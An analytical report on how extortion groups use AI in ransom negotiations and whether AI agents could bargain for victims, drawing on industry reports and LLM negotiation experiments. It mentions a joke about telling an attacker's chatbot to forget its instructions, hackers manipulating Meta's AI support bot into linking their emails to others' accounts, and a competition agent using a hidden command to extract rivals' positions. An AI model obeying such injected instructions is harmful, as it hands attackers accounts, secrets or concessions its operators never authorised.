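The reliability of a report that attackers used AI in a negotiation depends on who made it. Negotiators see only the messages they receive and usually have to guess whether a person or a program wrote them. Extortion groups advertise AI to attract affiliates, so they have a reason to exaggerate. AI companies can see what criminals typed into their models, but they choose which cases to publish.

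### Chatbots that greet the victim

In June 2025 someone using the name "$$$" launched a ransomware-as-a-service brand called Global Group on RAMP, a Russian-language crime forum. The same person had already run the operations Eldorado, BlackLock and Mamona. *GLOBAL GROUP*, Büyükkaya's (2025) analysis for the security company EclecticIQ, describes the group's recruitment video for affiliates. The video offered them 85% of each ransom, a control panel that worked on a phone, and negotiation by AI, so that an affiliate who spoke no English could still extort an English-speaking company.

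Researchers at another company, Picus Security, examined the group's malware, servers and negotiation pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*, victims reached a private page where a chatbot opened the conversation. They could upload a locked file for a free test, and a timer ran while they decided. The affiliate could watch the chat, set the deadline and step in at any point.

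Picus also reviewed chat transcripts, in which demands reached 9.5 bitcoin, about $1 million at the time, and the threats to publish data escalated. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* presents these as demands made by chatbots. But Büyükkaya published a picture of a chat, probably from the same conversation, with a demand of the same size, and wrote that an affiliate had made the demand and given the victim 48 hours. Affiliates can type into the same chat, so it is hard to tell from a transcript which lines the chatbot wrote. These accounts are good evidence that Global Group put a chatbot in front of its victims. None of them describes a counteroffer, a discount or a payment, so they are hardly any evidence that the chatbot could bargain.

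Global Group also had little need for a chatbot. Intrinsec's *Global Group* (2025) counts more than 30 claimed victims between early June and 20 August 2025, after which the group named no new ones. One person could have handled that rate of about three a week during office hours, and Intrinsec saw few signs of affiliates. Qilin listed about 25 victims a week in the first half of 2026, so it would have much more use for a chatbot that works all night in many languages.

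Global Group's collapse seems unrelated to AI. "$$$" complained that a former programmer had stolen payments, and researchers found the real internet address of the group's leak site, according to GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025). The operator then announced a merger with another group.

The best evidence from live negotiations comes from Paul Caiazzo, chief threat officer at the security company Quorum Cyber. Urosevic's *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments* quotes him telling an insurance conference that his team often talks to a chatbot at first, and that this had begun within the past year. The chatbots pose as people and gather information from the victim. A human criminal takes over once the demand passes a certain sum or the talks drag on. Caiazzo gave no count of cases, and the article doesn't name any groups or explain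 how his team recognises a chatbot.

Grayson North, a negotiator at GuidePoint, had not yet encountered a ransomware group's chatbot in a negotiation as of August 2025, according to IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots*. He had received messages that read like a language model's work, but a person could have pasted them into the chat. He suspected that groups were still weighing the benefit of a chatbot against the trouble of training their own model. In the same article, James Turgal of the security company Optiv said that a few groups were using chatbots.

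All three accounts may be accurate, since each firm meets different attackers. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from what each firm counts as a "chatbot". Turgal's examples in *How AI has changed ransomware negotiations*, an SC Media opinion piece, include LockBit, Hive and Black Basta, whose sites relied on countdown timers, canned replies and operators who posed as support staff. None of these techniques needs a language model, and neither does Akira's scripted "support chat" greeting. A victim who gets polite, fluent and slightly irrelevant answers can't easily tell whether they come from a template, a language model or an inattentive person.

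A chatbot interferes with some of a negotiator's methods. North's team often appeals to the attacker's feelings, for instance by saying that the client is a small firm founded by two brothers. A language model may reply sympathetically, but that won't help much if the attackers haven't let it lower the price. North said he would probably ask to speak to a human. Requests for proof, such as a list of stolen files, would still make sense.

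North also joked about telling a chatbot to forget its instructions and hand over the decryptor for a penny, though he wouldn't recommend trying it. Attackers have reason to worry about such tricks. According to GuidePoint Security, pro-Iranian hackers got Meta's AI support bot to link their email addresses to prominent Instagram accounts in June 2026, which let them reset the passwords. A ransomware group whose chatbot could set prices or release decryptors would run a similar risk. That may be one reason why, in Caiazzo's experience, people take over from chatbots when the sums are large.

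### Reading stolen files to set the price

FulcrumSec is a data-only extortion group that appeared in autumn 2025. Uren describes its break-ins as simple. The group doesn't need AI to exploit exposed passwords, unpatched software and badly configured storage, but it does use AI on the files after stealing them.

In one negotiation, FulcrumSec explained to a victim, apparently a lender, how the records in the victim's databases fit together. GuidePoint Security published a re-created version of the message without the identifying details. The group said it could assemble any customer's name, address, bank account, income, credit score and loan history. It said it also had staff notes about the most difficult moments in the lives of hundreds of thousands of customers.

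In the message, FulcrumSec also addressed a defence the lender might have raised, that it had scrambled many of the identity numbers. FulcrumSec said it had reversed the scrambling within minutes. It added that the lender had protected its customers' passwords properly, so its staff knew how to protect the identity numbers and had chosen not to. That remark would be useful to anyone who sued the company.

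GuidePoint did not see a language model at work. It inferred one for three reasons:

- The analysis was far more complex than FulcrumSec's usual work.
- The English was clearer and more exact than negotiators expect from groups of non-native speakers, without the clumsy phrases that once hinted at an attacker's origin.
- The talks were too short for a person to untangle such a complicated database.

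The argument from time is weaker than it looks, because attackers can study the data before they make contact. Claims Journal (2026) reports that FulcrumSec claims to have spent more than two months inside the network of another victim, the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. According to the re-created message, nearly every table contained the same identifier, which would make the analysis much easier for a person, though the group may have played down the difficulty to embarrass the lender. The argument from language holds only if nobody in FulcrumSec is a native speaker.

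FulcrumSec's own claims support GuidePoint's inference. After breaking into the technology company Avnet in October 2025, the group claimed that it had used an OpenAI access key stolen from Avnet to have ChatGPT summarise the company's data. Taken together, the evidence makes it very likely that the group regularly uses AI to read stolen files, but it is less certain that AI produced this particular analysis.

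Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more direct evidence of the same practice in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, copy data and prepare demands. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances, number of employees and industry regulations. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and penalties for delay.

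Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared several ways to make money from the same data. The criminal could extort the organisation, sell the files to other criminals or threaten individuals, such as a charity's donors. These alternatives matter to a victim deciding whether to pay. An attacker who could sell the files for $100,000 has little reason to accept less for keeping them private, and a dishonest one could take the ransom and sell them anyway.

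This is stronger evidence than GuidePoint's because Anthropic could examine how the criminal had used its product. The sample notes in the report are simulations, though, and the case study mentions no payments or replies from victims. So it documents AI choosing and writing an opening demand, but no negotiation after that.

Criminals analysed stolen data long before they had language models, and some groups employed specialists to do it. SANS estimates that AI can now do in hours what took those specialists weeks. This should help small groups most, because they could not afford specialists.

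### Company revenue and the cost of a leak

Many attackers look up the victim's revenue in a business database such as Crunchbase or ZoomInfo instead of reading the stolen files. Intel 471 puts the resulting demands at 1% to 5% of yearly revenue. Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford, but in data-only extortion, what it should pay depends on how much harm paying would prevent.

Suppose attackers steal data from two companies with the same revenue. Each company believes that paying would cut the chance of publication from 80% to 30%.

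| | Engineering firm | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100 million | $100 million |
| Demand at 2% of revenue | $2 million | $2 million |
| What the attackers took | Old invoices | Customers' identity and loan records |
| Cost of publication | $200,000 | $8 million |
| Most the company should pay for silence | $100,000 | $4 million |

An attacker who looked only at revenue would ask the engineering firm for 20 times its limit and the lender for half its limit. Reading the files would let the attacker drop the engineering firm quickly and press the lender harder, though it wouldn't make a promise of silence any more believable.

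FulcrumSec opened with a demand of $25 million from Novo Nordisk. The group clearly didn't use the usual percentages of revenue, since even 1% of the company's yearly sales would have been more than $400 million. It justified the sum by the data it claimed to hold, 1.3 terabytes in 700,717 files, including details of five undisclosed drug programmes. The group told DataBreaches.net that a team of AI agents had studied the company's private AI models. It also said it believed the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work, according to Uren.

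That estimate was part of a sales pitch. Even if it was right, a legitimate drug company could hardly use the files without risking ruinous lawsuits, so the group could not have sold them for close to the value of the time saved. ACS's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* mentions that Novo Nordisk received a $50 million demand at about the same time over a separate, smaller theft. A demand twice as large for less data suggests that at least one of the two amounts had little to do with what the data was worth.

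FulcrumSec said that Novo Nordisk replied from an anonymous email address about two days after the first message, proved its identity by asking for particular files that only the company would know about, and then refused to pay. The group said it was exploring private sales, and published 264 gigabytes. It later released a second batch that allegedly contained 30 AI models and 70 datasets, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*. SecurityWeek's *Cybercrime Group Claims Novo Nordisk Hack* reported that Novo Nordisk confirmed intruders had copied clinical-trial data without patients' names, but Reuters could not verify the data that the group posted.

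FulcrumSec withheld some personal data and information about factory equipment, and called this harm reduction. It also told Reuters that it would rather publish stolen data than sell it, because publication is a better warning to future victims. If that is true, the group is giving up money to make its future threats more believable.

There is no good evidence on whether AI analysis works. One refusal does little to show that it fails, because 85% of Coveware's data-only clients refused to pay in the same quarter. GuidePoint doesn't report whether the lender paid, and the leaked records of the Silent Ransom Group, if accurate, suggest that criminals can extract millions from law firms without AI analysis.

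### Threats written for lawyers and reporters

FulcrumSec also prepares material for people outside the negotiation. After the Avnet theft, it sent the malware-research account vx-underground a finished report containing the group's history and motives, a full list of files, an explanation of their contents and a note on the design of its logo. The account's owner said the group had done "every bit of research and write up for me". A reporter who receives such material can publish sooner, which makes the threat of publicity more serious for the next victim.

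The group described Novo Nordisk's security as "absolutely catastrophic". Uren thinks this language was meant to attract class-action lawyers, who sue on behalf of many people over the same harm. The company would then have to weigh the cost of a lawsuit as well as the cost of the leak.

DragonForce, which had the third-highest number of listed victims in the second quarter of 2026, tells victims and potential affiliates that it has lawyers on its staff. This suggests to victims that the group knows exactly which regulators would punish them for a leak. GuidePoint Security says the claim is almost certainly false and believes the "lawyer" is a language model.

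GuidePoint gives less evidence here than for FulcrumSec. It quotes no message from the supposed lawyers and doesn't explain how it ruled out a human adviser. Its main argument is that it would be absurd for a criminal group to employ experts in international data law. But Help Net Security reported that groups can hire outside help with legal analysis, and ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* lists in-house legal services among the Qilin group's 2025 innovations. A criminal could also write a frightening paragraph about data law without a lawyer or AI. GuidePoint sells negotiation services, and after describing both groups it advises leaving negotiations to trained professionals.

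Snape (2026), in *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, reports that lawyers at the firm Kennedys warned that established extortion groups had begun to send victims threats containing AI-generated analyses of the stolen data and its legal consequences. Kennedys partner Arran Roberts said in July 2026 that the firm had only really started seeing these analyses in the previous couple of months. His colleague Alexandra O'Hare said the practice was not yet widespread.

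Some of these analyses may rest on guesses about what a company of that kind usually holds. Roberts said the firm doesn't know how the attackers produced the analyses, or whether they have the documents described. The lawyers' belief that AI wrote the analyses is therefore partly a judgement, though a plausible one.

O'Hare described one analysis that listed the largest fines theoretically possible, without considering the type of data or the mitigating factors that regulators weigh. Under the EU's data-protection law, for example, the maximum for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore receive an analysis that correctly puts its maximum fine at €40 million.

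That number would mislead the company even if it expected a strict regulator, because it will usually have to report the theft anyway, and paying the attackers doesn't cancel the fine. Suppose its own lawyers expect a fine of €1 million if the data stays private and €1.2 million if the attackers publish it. Only the €200,000 difference depends on publication. If paying would cut the chance of publication by 50 percentage points, the risk of a larger fine justifies paying at most €100,000 more, which is one four-hundredth of the figure in the analysis.

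Attackers gain most from these documents in the first days, before the victim's investigators know what was stolen. A frightened company may notify customers too early, which Snape's article describes as one of the most significant mistakes. Customers will immediately want to know which of their data was taken, and the company can't yet tell them.

The same documents can help the victim. O'Hare pointed out that references to particular folders show forensic teams where to look and let the company prepare notices to regulators and the people affected. The negotiator can also check the details. If an analysis described payroll files on a server that had never held any, the attackers would probably be guessing about the rest too.

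### When the hacking works and the extortion doesn't

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported on JADEPUFFER, which it called an extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Uren considers the hacking very good and the extortion poorly thought out. The malware encrypted victims' files without storing the keys or sending them to anyone, so nobody could unlock the files. The ransom note gave a bitcoin address that Bitcoin's own documentation uses as an example. It looks like a model copied the address and nobody checked it. The email address in the note did not appear in any victim forum or threat database.

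A victim who paid would have received nothing. The routine request to unlock two or three files for free would have revealed this, because the attackers had no key.

Uren also describes two lone hackers who used AI to break into organizations. One used several language models to get into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. The other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Both struggled to make money from their access.

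Reputation is probably part of the explanation. GuidePoint Security reports that attackers often tell its negotiators to "Google them", and that the group Rhysida invites journalists to get in touch and asks readers to send it news coverage of its attacks. A language model can write a fluent ransom note in seconds, but it can't give a lone hacker a record of restoring victims' files. The criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case may have had the same problem, since the campaign had no well-known name behind it.

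Uren divides criminals too neatly into technically minded ones who use AI to hack and sophisticated ones who use it to negotiate. His own article partly contradicts this. It links FortiBleed, an AI-driven campaign to steal passwords, to the established groups INC and Lynx, which then used the passwords for data extortion. Uren thinks they are attacking more organisations to make up for lower payment rates.

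Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a well-known data-extortion group, have also used AI mainly to break in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how they used Claude to find exposed passwords, get into networks and copy data. One of them stole the data of about 200 customers of a software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At a technology company, the attackers copied more than a terabyte of data and put it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. In these cases the attackers relied on an ordinary threat to publish, and by Anthropic's account they used Claude mostly before making the demand.

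One of the attackers also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted. The money came from their bug-bounty programmes, which reward people who report security flaws.

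## Can AI help a victim negotiate?

AI can help a victim prepare for a negotiation, mainly by reading and sorting information faster than people can. It is much less certain that AI can bargain well with criminals. No incident-response firm appears to have said publicly that it lets an AI agent talk to attackers without supervision, but these firms say little about their methods, so some may do it.

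Negotiating involves several jobs, and the evidence for using AI differs between them:

| Job | What exists in ransom cases |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the attackers took | Attackers use AI for this, and victims could use the same method |
| Searching a group's past cases | A prototype and some research |
| Checking who the attackers are and what they claim | Responders have demonstrated it, with human checks |
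| Translating | Attackers use AI for this, and victims could too |
| Drafting messages | Negotiators have discussed it and some advise against it |
| Rehearsing | A proposal, though AI practice partners exist for ordinary bargaining |
| Advising during the talks | A proposal |
| Bargaining alone | A proposal, with no known use |

### Preparing for the talks

FulcrumSec and the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 report used AI to read stolen files, and a victim's team could do the same with its own copies. The team has an advantage because it knows what the folders and databases are for. What it finds affects how much the attacker's promise of silence is worth to the company. But the team still has to find out which files left the network, and a language model can't work that out if the logs are missing.

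A group's history is easier to research. DePalma and Chapman's *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* describes an open-source prototype that DePalma, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated in March 2026. Every six hours it collects newly listed victims from ransomware.live, adds what the site records about each group and passes everything to a language model. The model fills in fixed fields, such as a threat level, so other programs can use its answers. The system can run on an organisation's own computers, so a victim wouldn't have to send confidential details to an AI provider. The demonstrated version warns organisations about active groups. A more advanced one includes "negotiation intelligence", but DePalma and Chapman don't explain what that covers.

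*Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman and DePalma, 2026) reports that DePalma showed a month earlier how AI can pick out details in a ransom note that a distressed client might miss. One such detail is an ordinary email address where an established group would have a dark-web site. AI can also suggest who is responsible. For example, attackers who used LockBit's leaked software and cheap infrastructure are more likely to be opportunists than a major group.

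Chapman and DePalma put such identifications at low to medium confidence and warn that models invent file paths and details about attackers. An invented detail could lead the company to refuse a lawful payment because it mistakes the attacker for a sanctioned group, or to make an illegal payment because it mistakes a sanctioned group for an unlisted one.

### During the talks

Translation is routine work for a language model. A victim's negotiator should still keep the original wording of the messages, since odd phrases can help identify the attackers.

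Drafting messages with AI needs more care because a careless sentence can cost the victim money. Grayson North of GuidePoint expects negotiators who meet an attacker's chatbot to mostly send standard messages that the client has approved, according to IT Brew. The same approval would suit messages that an AI drafts for the victim. Speaking about attackers' chatbots, North also said that nobody can hold a computer accountable. That applies to a victim's AI too, so a named person has to be responsible for each message.

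James Turgal of Optiv makes the broadest proposals in his SC Media column. He recommends that companies rehearse attacks with AI-enabled scenarios. He suggests that during the talks AI could analyse the attacker's tone, propose counteroffers, predict the likely settlement and identify groups that break their promises. He also writes that negotiators can now use bots to engage or stall attackers, but names no firm that does so.

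Ordinary businesses have gone further in using AI to negotiate. In 2022, Walmart began using a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that were too numerous for its staff to handle individually, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Vaccaro and colleagues also offered winners of their bargaining competition a training course with AI counterparts, so the kind of practice partner a ransom negotiator might want already exists.

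### What ransom transcripts can teach

An AI adviser would need examples to learn from, and few are public. *Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics* (Underhill, 2026) summarises a study of 246 leaked transcripts from 2020 to 2026 by the security company Nord Security. About a quarter ended in payment. Some attackers reacted badly when victims mentioned the police, but only 2.8% of victims did so (about seven transcripts). An AI system that learned from these chats never to mention the police would be relying on very little evidence.

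The Nord study also gives a rough benchmark for AI to beat. Victims with professional negotiators got a median discount of 62.5%, compared with 46.2% for those who negotiated themselves. On a $1 million demand, that is a difference of $163,000. But only about 27% of the victims, or roughly 66, had professional help, and if a quarter of those paid, there were about 17 payments. It can also be hard to tell from a chat whether the writer is an employee or a professional posing as one. Meurs and colleagues found no detectable difference in discount size between victims with and without professional help, so hiring a professional may help less than Nord's figures suggest.

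Most research on the wording of ransom chats doesn't address price. Cerutti and colleagues labelled each message by what the writer was doing, but left the question of which arguments lower a ransom to future work. An AI system that imitated these chats would learn that victims usually appeal to fairness in the middle of a negotiation, but not whether doing so lowers the ransom.

The same labels are of limited use for identifying attackers. Some small groups had striking profiles, such as Cloak, whose messages were all orders, but these were based on very few chats. The larger groups Conti, REvil, Hive and Black Basta had similar profiles. Cerutti and colleagues describe earlier work in which Fujima, Kumamoto and Yoshida used ChatGPT to look for patterns in the language and strategy of ransomware messages. The three researchers wanted security teams to make more use of this kind of analysis.

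Researchers have also had ChatGPT and Claude negotiate in simulated attacks involving encryption or stolen data. They found that both models were accurate, adaptable and resistant to psychological manipulation, but sometimes made things up.

Success against a simulated criminal is weak evidence of how the model would do against a real one. A simulated criminal has no reputation to protect and no partners demanding a share. It can't find the victim's insurance policy in a stolen folder, phone the victim's customers or disappear for three weeks. If a language model plays the criminal, it may also concede more easily than a person would, because developers train most chatbots to be agreeable.

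Researchers could learn more by showing a model the first half of a real negotiation and asking it to predict the attacker's next price. They could then compare its prediction with the actual price and with a negotiator's guess. The negotiations would have to be new, because the model may have been trained on the published ones.

### How much a better model gains

Experiments on AI bargaining mostly involve buying and selling. They are useful because researchers can set each side's limit and measure how much of the range between the limits each side wins.

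*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament among five models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In the deals they made, the strongest buyer, OpenAI's o3, kept 47% of the range on average, and the weakest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept 24%.

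The invented company from earlier would pay at most $890,000 on the first day, and its attacker would accept as little as $300,000. If the same shares applied, the company would pay about $612,000 with o3 and about $747,000 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using o3 would save it $135,000, but two days of talks would cost it more than that, at $90,000 a day. With good backups, it would have had no reason to pay even the attacker's minimum.

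More recent models also differ widely in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench*, a set of tests from August 2026, had 18 models haggle with simulated suppliers. A buyer that accepts the first quote scores 0.50. The models' scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. If a score of 1 means paying only the supplier's cost, the best model closed about 62% of the gap between the first quote and that cost, and the worst about 19%.

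Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured what happens when one side has the weaker model. Nine models negotiated prices for real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, with the seller's cost estimated by GPT-4o. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, sellers using one of three weaker models earned 7% to 14% less, and buyers using them paid 1% to 2% more. The buyers' difference matters because the DeepSeek-R1 buyer got a discount of only 6.1%, and the two weakest buyers got about half that. Attackers usually have much more room to lower their price than a shop does, so a victim with a weak agent could lose far more in a ransom negotiation.

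Anthropic ran a similar test with real belongings in *Project Deal* (2026), where 69 employees let Claude agents trade for them without approving any of the deals. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people the smaller model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. Opus buyers paid an average of $2.45 less than Haiku buyers for the same item, and the mean price was about $20.

Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. A ransom victim would find it even harder to spot a poor agent because it negotiates only once, whereas Anthropic could compare sales of the same bicycle across four markets.

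The most capable model may not be the best negotiator. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, the stronger one did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 won 37.9% of the gains, while one using the smaller GPT-5-mini won 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller when it faced the other companies' best models. A firm choosing a model for ransom talks would therefore have to test how well each one bargains.

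### Limits and budgets

An agent that agrees to more than the client can pay is worse than one that gets a small discount. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the oldest and smallest models exceeded their budgets most often. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 2% to 3% for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Every breach occurred when the budget was below the shop price, which is the position of a victim facing a demand it can't afford.

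Newer models are much more reliable at staying within their limits. Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, no model acting as a buyer accepted a price above its limit in more than 1% of cases. This may be partly because the instructions told each agent to recall its limit and do the sum before acting.

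Pressure still mattered in that tournament. In a third of the listings, no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. In these cases, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer.

A separate program can block any offer above an approved sum, so the client needn't rely on the model to respect the limit. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of this kind for weaker models. It works well in a system like the one Bergemann and colleagues used, where an agent could chat freely but made binding offers only through a separate command. A ransom chat has no such command. If an agent writes that the company "might be able to find $500,000", the attackers will treat the sum as an offer, so the program would have to check every message.

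Agents can also overpay without exceeding their limit. Zhu and colleagues found that buying agents with generous budgets tended to accept any price within them. Their discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller than those of agents with the tightest budgets. Some of the weaker agents told the seller their budget when asked and paid more than the shop price. The obvious remedy is for the victim to approve one offer at a time and keep its maximum out of the agent's instructions.

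An agent can also overpay by choosing too quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A ransom victim can't choose between competing sellers, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but attackers also exploit haste. They often take 25% to 70% off the first demand if a company engages quickly, according to Nord researcher Mantas Sabeckis in the study that Underhill summarises. An agent that accepted such an offer right away would miss any later reductions.

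### Which style works

Vaccaro and colleagues ran the largest test of bargaining style, a competition in which 253 entrants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers used another model to rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

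Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression on the other side, but they got worse terms in those deals, while dominant agents got better terms. The best all-round agent had instructions to work out its goals, its limit and the other side's likely priorities before it began. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked above 93% of entrants for the value it won for itself. The agent that won the most value used a hidden command to make rival agents reveal their positions, a tactic that wouldn't work on a human criminal.

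Firm bargaining also worked well in the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price enough to close 96% of possible deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got the worst prices and closed the fewest deals.

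In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to the price. The two results may not conflict, because Anthropic's traders were colleagues with small sums at stake, and one line of instructions is a much weaker change than switching models.

Liang and Xu found that patience had a larger effect. How much the researchers told the agents they would lose by delaying accounted for 90% of the variation in how buyer and seller divided the gains. This suggests that a victim should tell its agent to bargain as though it had plenty of time. However, the researchers gave both agents these figures and the agents accepted them as true, whereas attackers who have locked a hospital's computers won't believe that it can wait.

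The attacker's opening price is also a problem for the victim. Sellers named the first price in the tournament, as attackers do in ransom talks, and won most of the gains in nearly every pairing. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller kept 68% of the gains. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at Salesforce in negotiations over several issues at once. The agents worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the result. Just giving an agent a file on a group's past concessions may therefore do little to improve its offers.

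The attackers may also treat an AI differently if they recognise it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which researchers labelled players "Human" or "AI". Players labelled Human offered about 3.3 points to opponents labelled Human and 2.4 to those labelled AI. The gap remained when the researchers described the AI as acting on somebody's behalf. It might be smaller in a ransom case, because an attacker has only one victim to bargain with in each chat, whereas players in a group can favour one opponent over another.

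### The case against AI replies

In *Don’t Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), Moty Cristal, a negotiator at the incident-response firm Sygnia, argues that victims shouldn't use a chatbot to answer attackers. He thinks AI is usually too insensitive to emotion to calm a tense exchange, and that it might encourage victims to write something hostile or announce that they won't pay. Some attackers keep hidden access to the network, and may encrypt more systems or wipe the data if they feel insulted or strung along. A skilled negotiator can also get a criminal to reveal how the break-in happened, or that the group badly needs cash and would accept less.

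The experiments give little support to the claim about tone. Vaccaro and colleagues' warm agents were polite and left a good impression. When 259 people negotiated with the agents, their impressions broadly matched those of the AI counterparts, with a correlation of 0.54. A language model also doesn't lose its temper late at night. Cristal was speaking in March 2025 about people turning to ChatGPT in a panic, and an agent with careful instructions and a human approving its messages would avoid much of what worried him. Sygnia also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells the services of human negotiators.

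His point about consequences is harder to answer. The experiments averaged results over thousands of small negotiations, in which a bad message costs a few dollars and no counterpart could damage the other side's property. One message that provokes an attacker to wipe a server could cost more than an agent saves across many successful cases, and a low error rate in the experiments can't rule out such a loss.

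The experiments also don't test Cristal's claim about drawing information out of criminals. In most of them, the only useful things to discover were the other side's limit or preferences. A ransom negotiator also wants to learn which server the attackers entered through, whether they still have access, and whether an affiliate has kept its own copy of the data. Cosentino and colleagues' agents were good at inferring what a counterpart wanted, which is encouraging, but their counterparts weren't criminals with reasons to lie about all of these things.

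### How a ransom differs from a purchase

An extortion victim that walks away from a negotiation may see its customers' records published, and the attacker can make refusal more harmful during the talks. A used-car buyer faces neither problem, because walking away means losing only the car on offer and the seller can't make the buyer's old car worse.

The experiments also give agents a fixed limit, but a ransom victim's limit changes as engineers test backups and lawyers read the stolen files. If the invented company's engineers found a good backup on the third day, its limit would drop by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agent would have to abandon the price it had been defending and explain the change to the attackers without revealing the backup.

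Products also have reference prices. Agents in the tournament could look up what an item had sold for, and Zhu and colleagues gave both sides the retail price. A decryptor has no retail price, and the best substitute is what the same group accepted from similar victims. The attackers may also have read the victim's financial accounts, which would make them better informed than any seller in these experiments.

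Perhaps the most important difference from commercial negotiation is how often a ransomware victim should refuse a deal. In E-Commerce Bench, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. Liang and Xu's agents reached one 98.9% of the time. That is a good result in a market where nearly every deal benefits both sides, but most of Coveware's clients recover without paying. An agent that habitually closes deals could lead a victim to pay when they would otherwise have refused, and a large discount would make the payment look like a success.

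Training can make a model too willing to accept bad deals. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models on examples of good bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. They then rewarded the models for their results against GPT-4.1. The models reached deals more often again but lost part of the increase in their share. The researchers blame a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly refusing a deal and accepting a bad one. A developer training an agent for ransom victims would have to reward it for walking away when the victim can recover without paying.

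A firm could learn how much these differences matter by having an agent draft a reply to every message in its live cases without sending any. Experienced negotiators could then compare the drafts with what their colleagues sent, without knowing which was which. This would reveal hostile wording, invented facts and offers above the client's limit at no risk to the client, but not whether the attackers would have accepted less.

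## Has AI shifted bargaining power?

AI has given attackers new negotiating tools, but the payment record doesn't show that they get more money from the victims they bargain with. Bargaining power here means the share of the gain from a deal that one side can secure, given what each side could do without a deal. On the first day, the hypothetical company described earlier would pay up to $890,000 and its attacker would accept as little as $300,000, so a deal creates a gain of $590,000. At a price of $620,000, the attacker gets $320,000 of that gain, or 54%.

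A group that breaks into twice as many companies may earn twice as much without bargaining any better, because its share of each deal stays the same. A group could also win a larger share of each deal while fewer victims have any reason to make one.

### What AI could change for each side

| What AI could change | Whom it helps | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge of the victim's losses | Attacker | It is worth little if the victim thinks paying achieves nothing |
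| The credibility of threats | Skilled attackers | Unskilled newcomers make promises less believable |
| The cost of each negotiation | Attackers, and victims too small to hire a negotiator | People still have to handle the money and the decryptor |
| The number of attacks | Attackers, through total income | It doesn't improve the terms of any one deal |
| The victim's knowledge of what attackers took | Victim | Logs may be missing |
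| The speed of recovery | Victim | AI may also help attackers destroy backups |

Attackers can earn more if they know what each victim would pay, as *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) explains. Suppose four victims would pay at most $10,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $80,000. An attacker who charges them all the same price earns the most at $50,000, which two of them would pay, for a total of $100,000. An attacker who knew every limit could charge each victim that amount and collect $170,000 from the four. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models would soon let attackers tailor demands to the contents of each infected device, though some of the attacks they tested still cost too much to run widely.

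The share of victims who pay has fallen by most counts, whereas it should be rising if attackers were already using AI to price ransoms well. Either few attackers price this way yet, or the most that many victims would pay is now so close to zero that attackers have little to discover.

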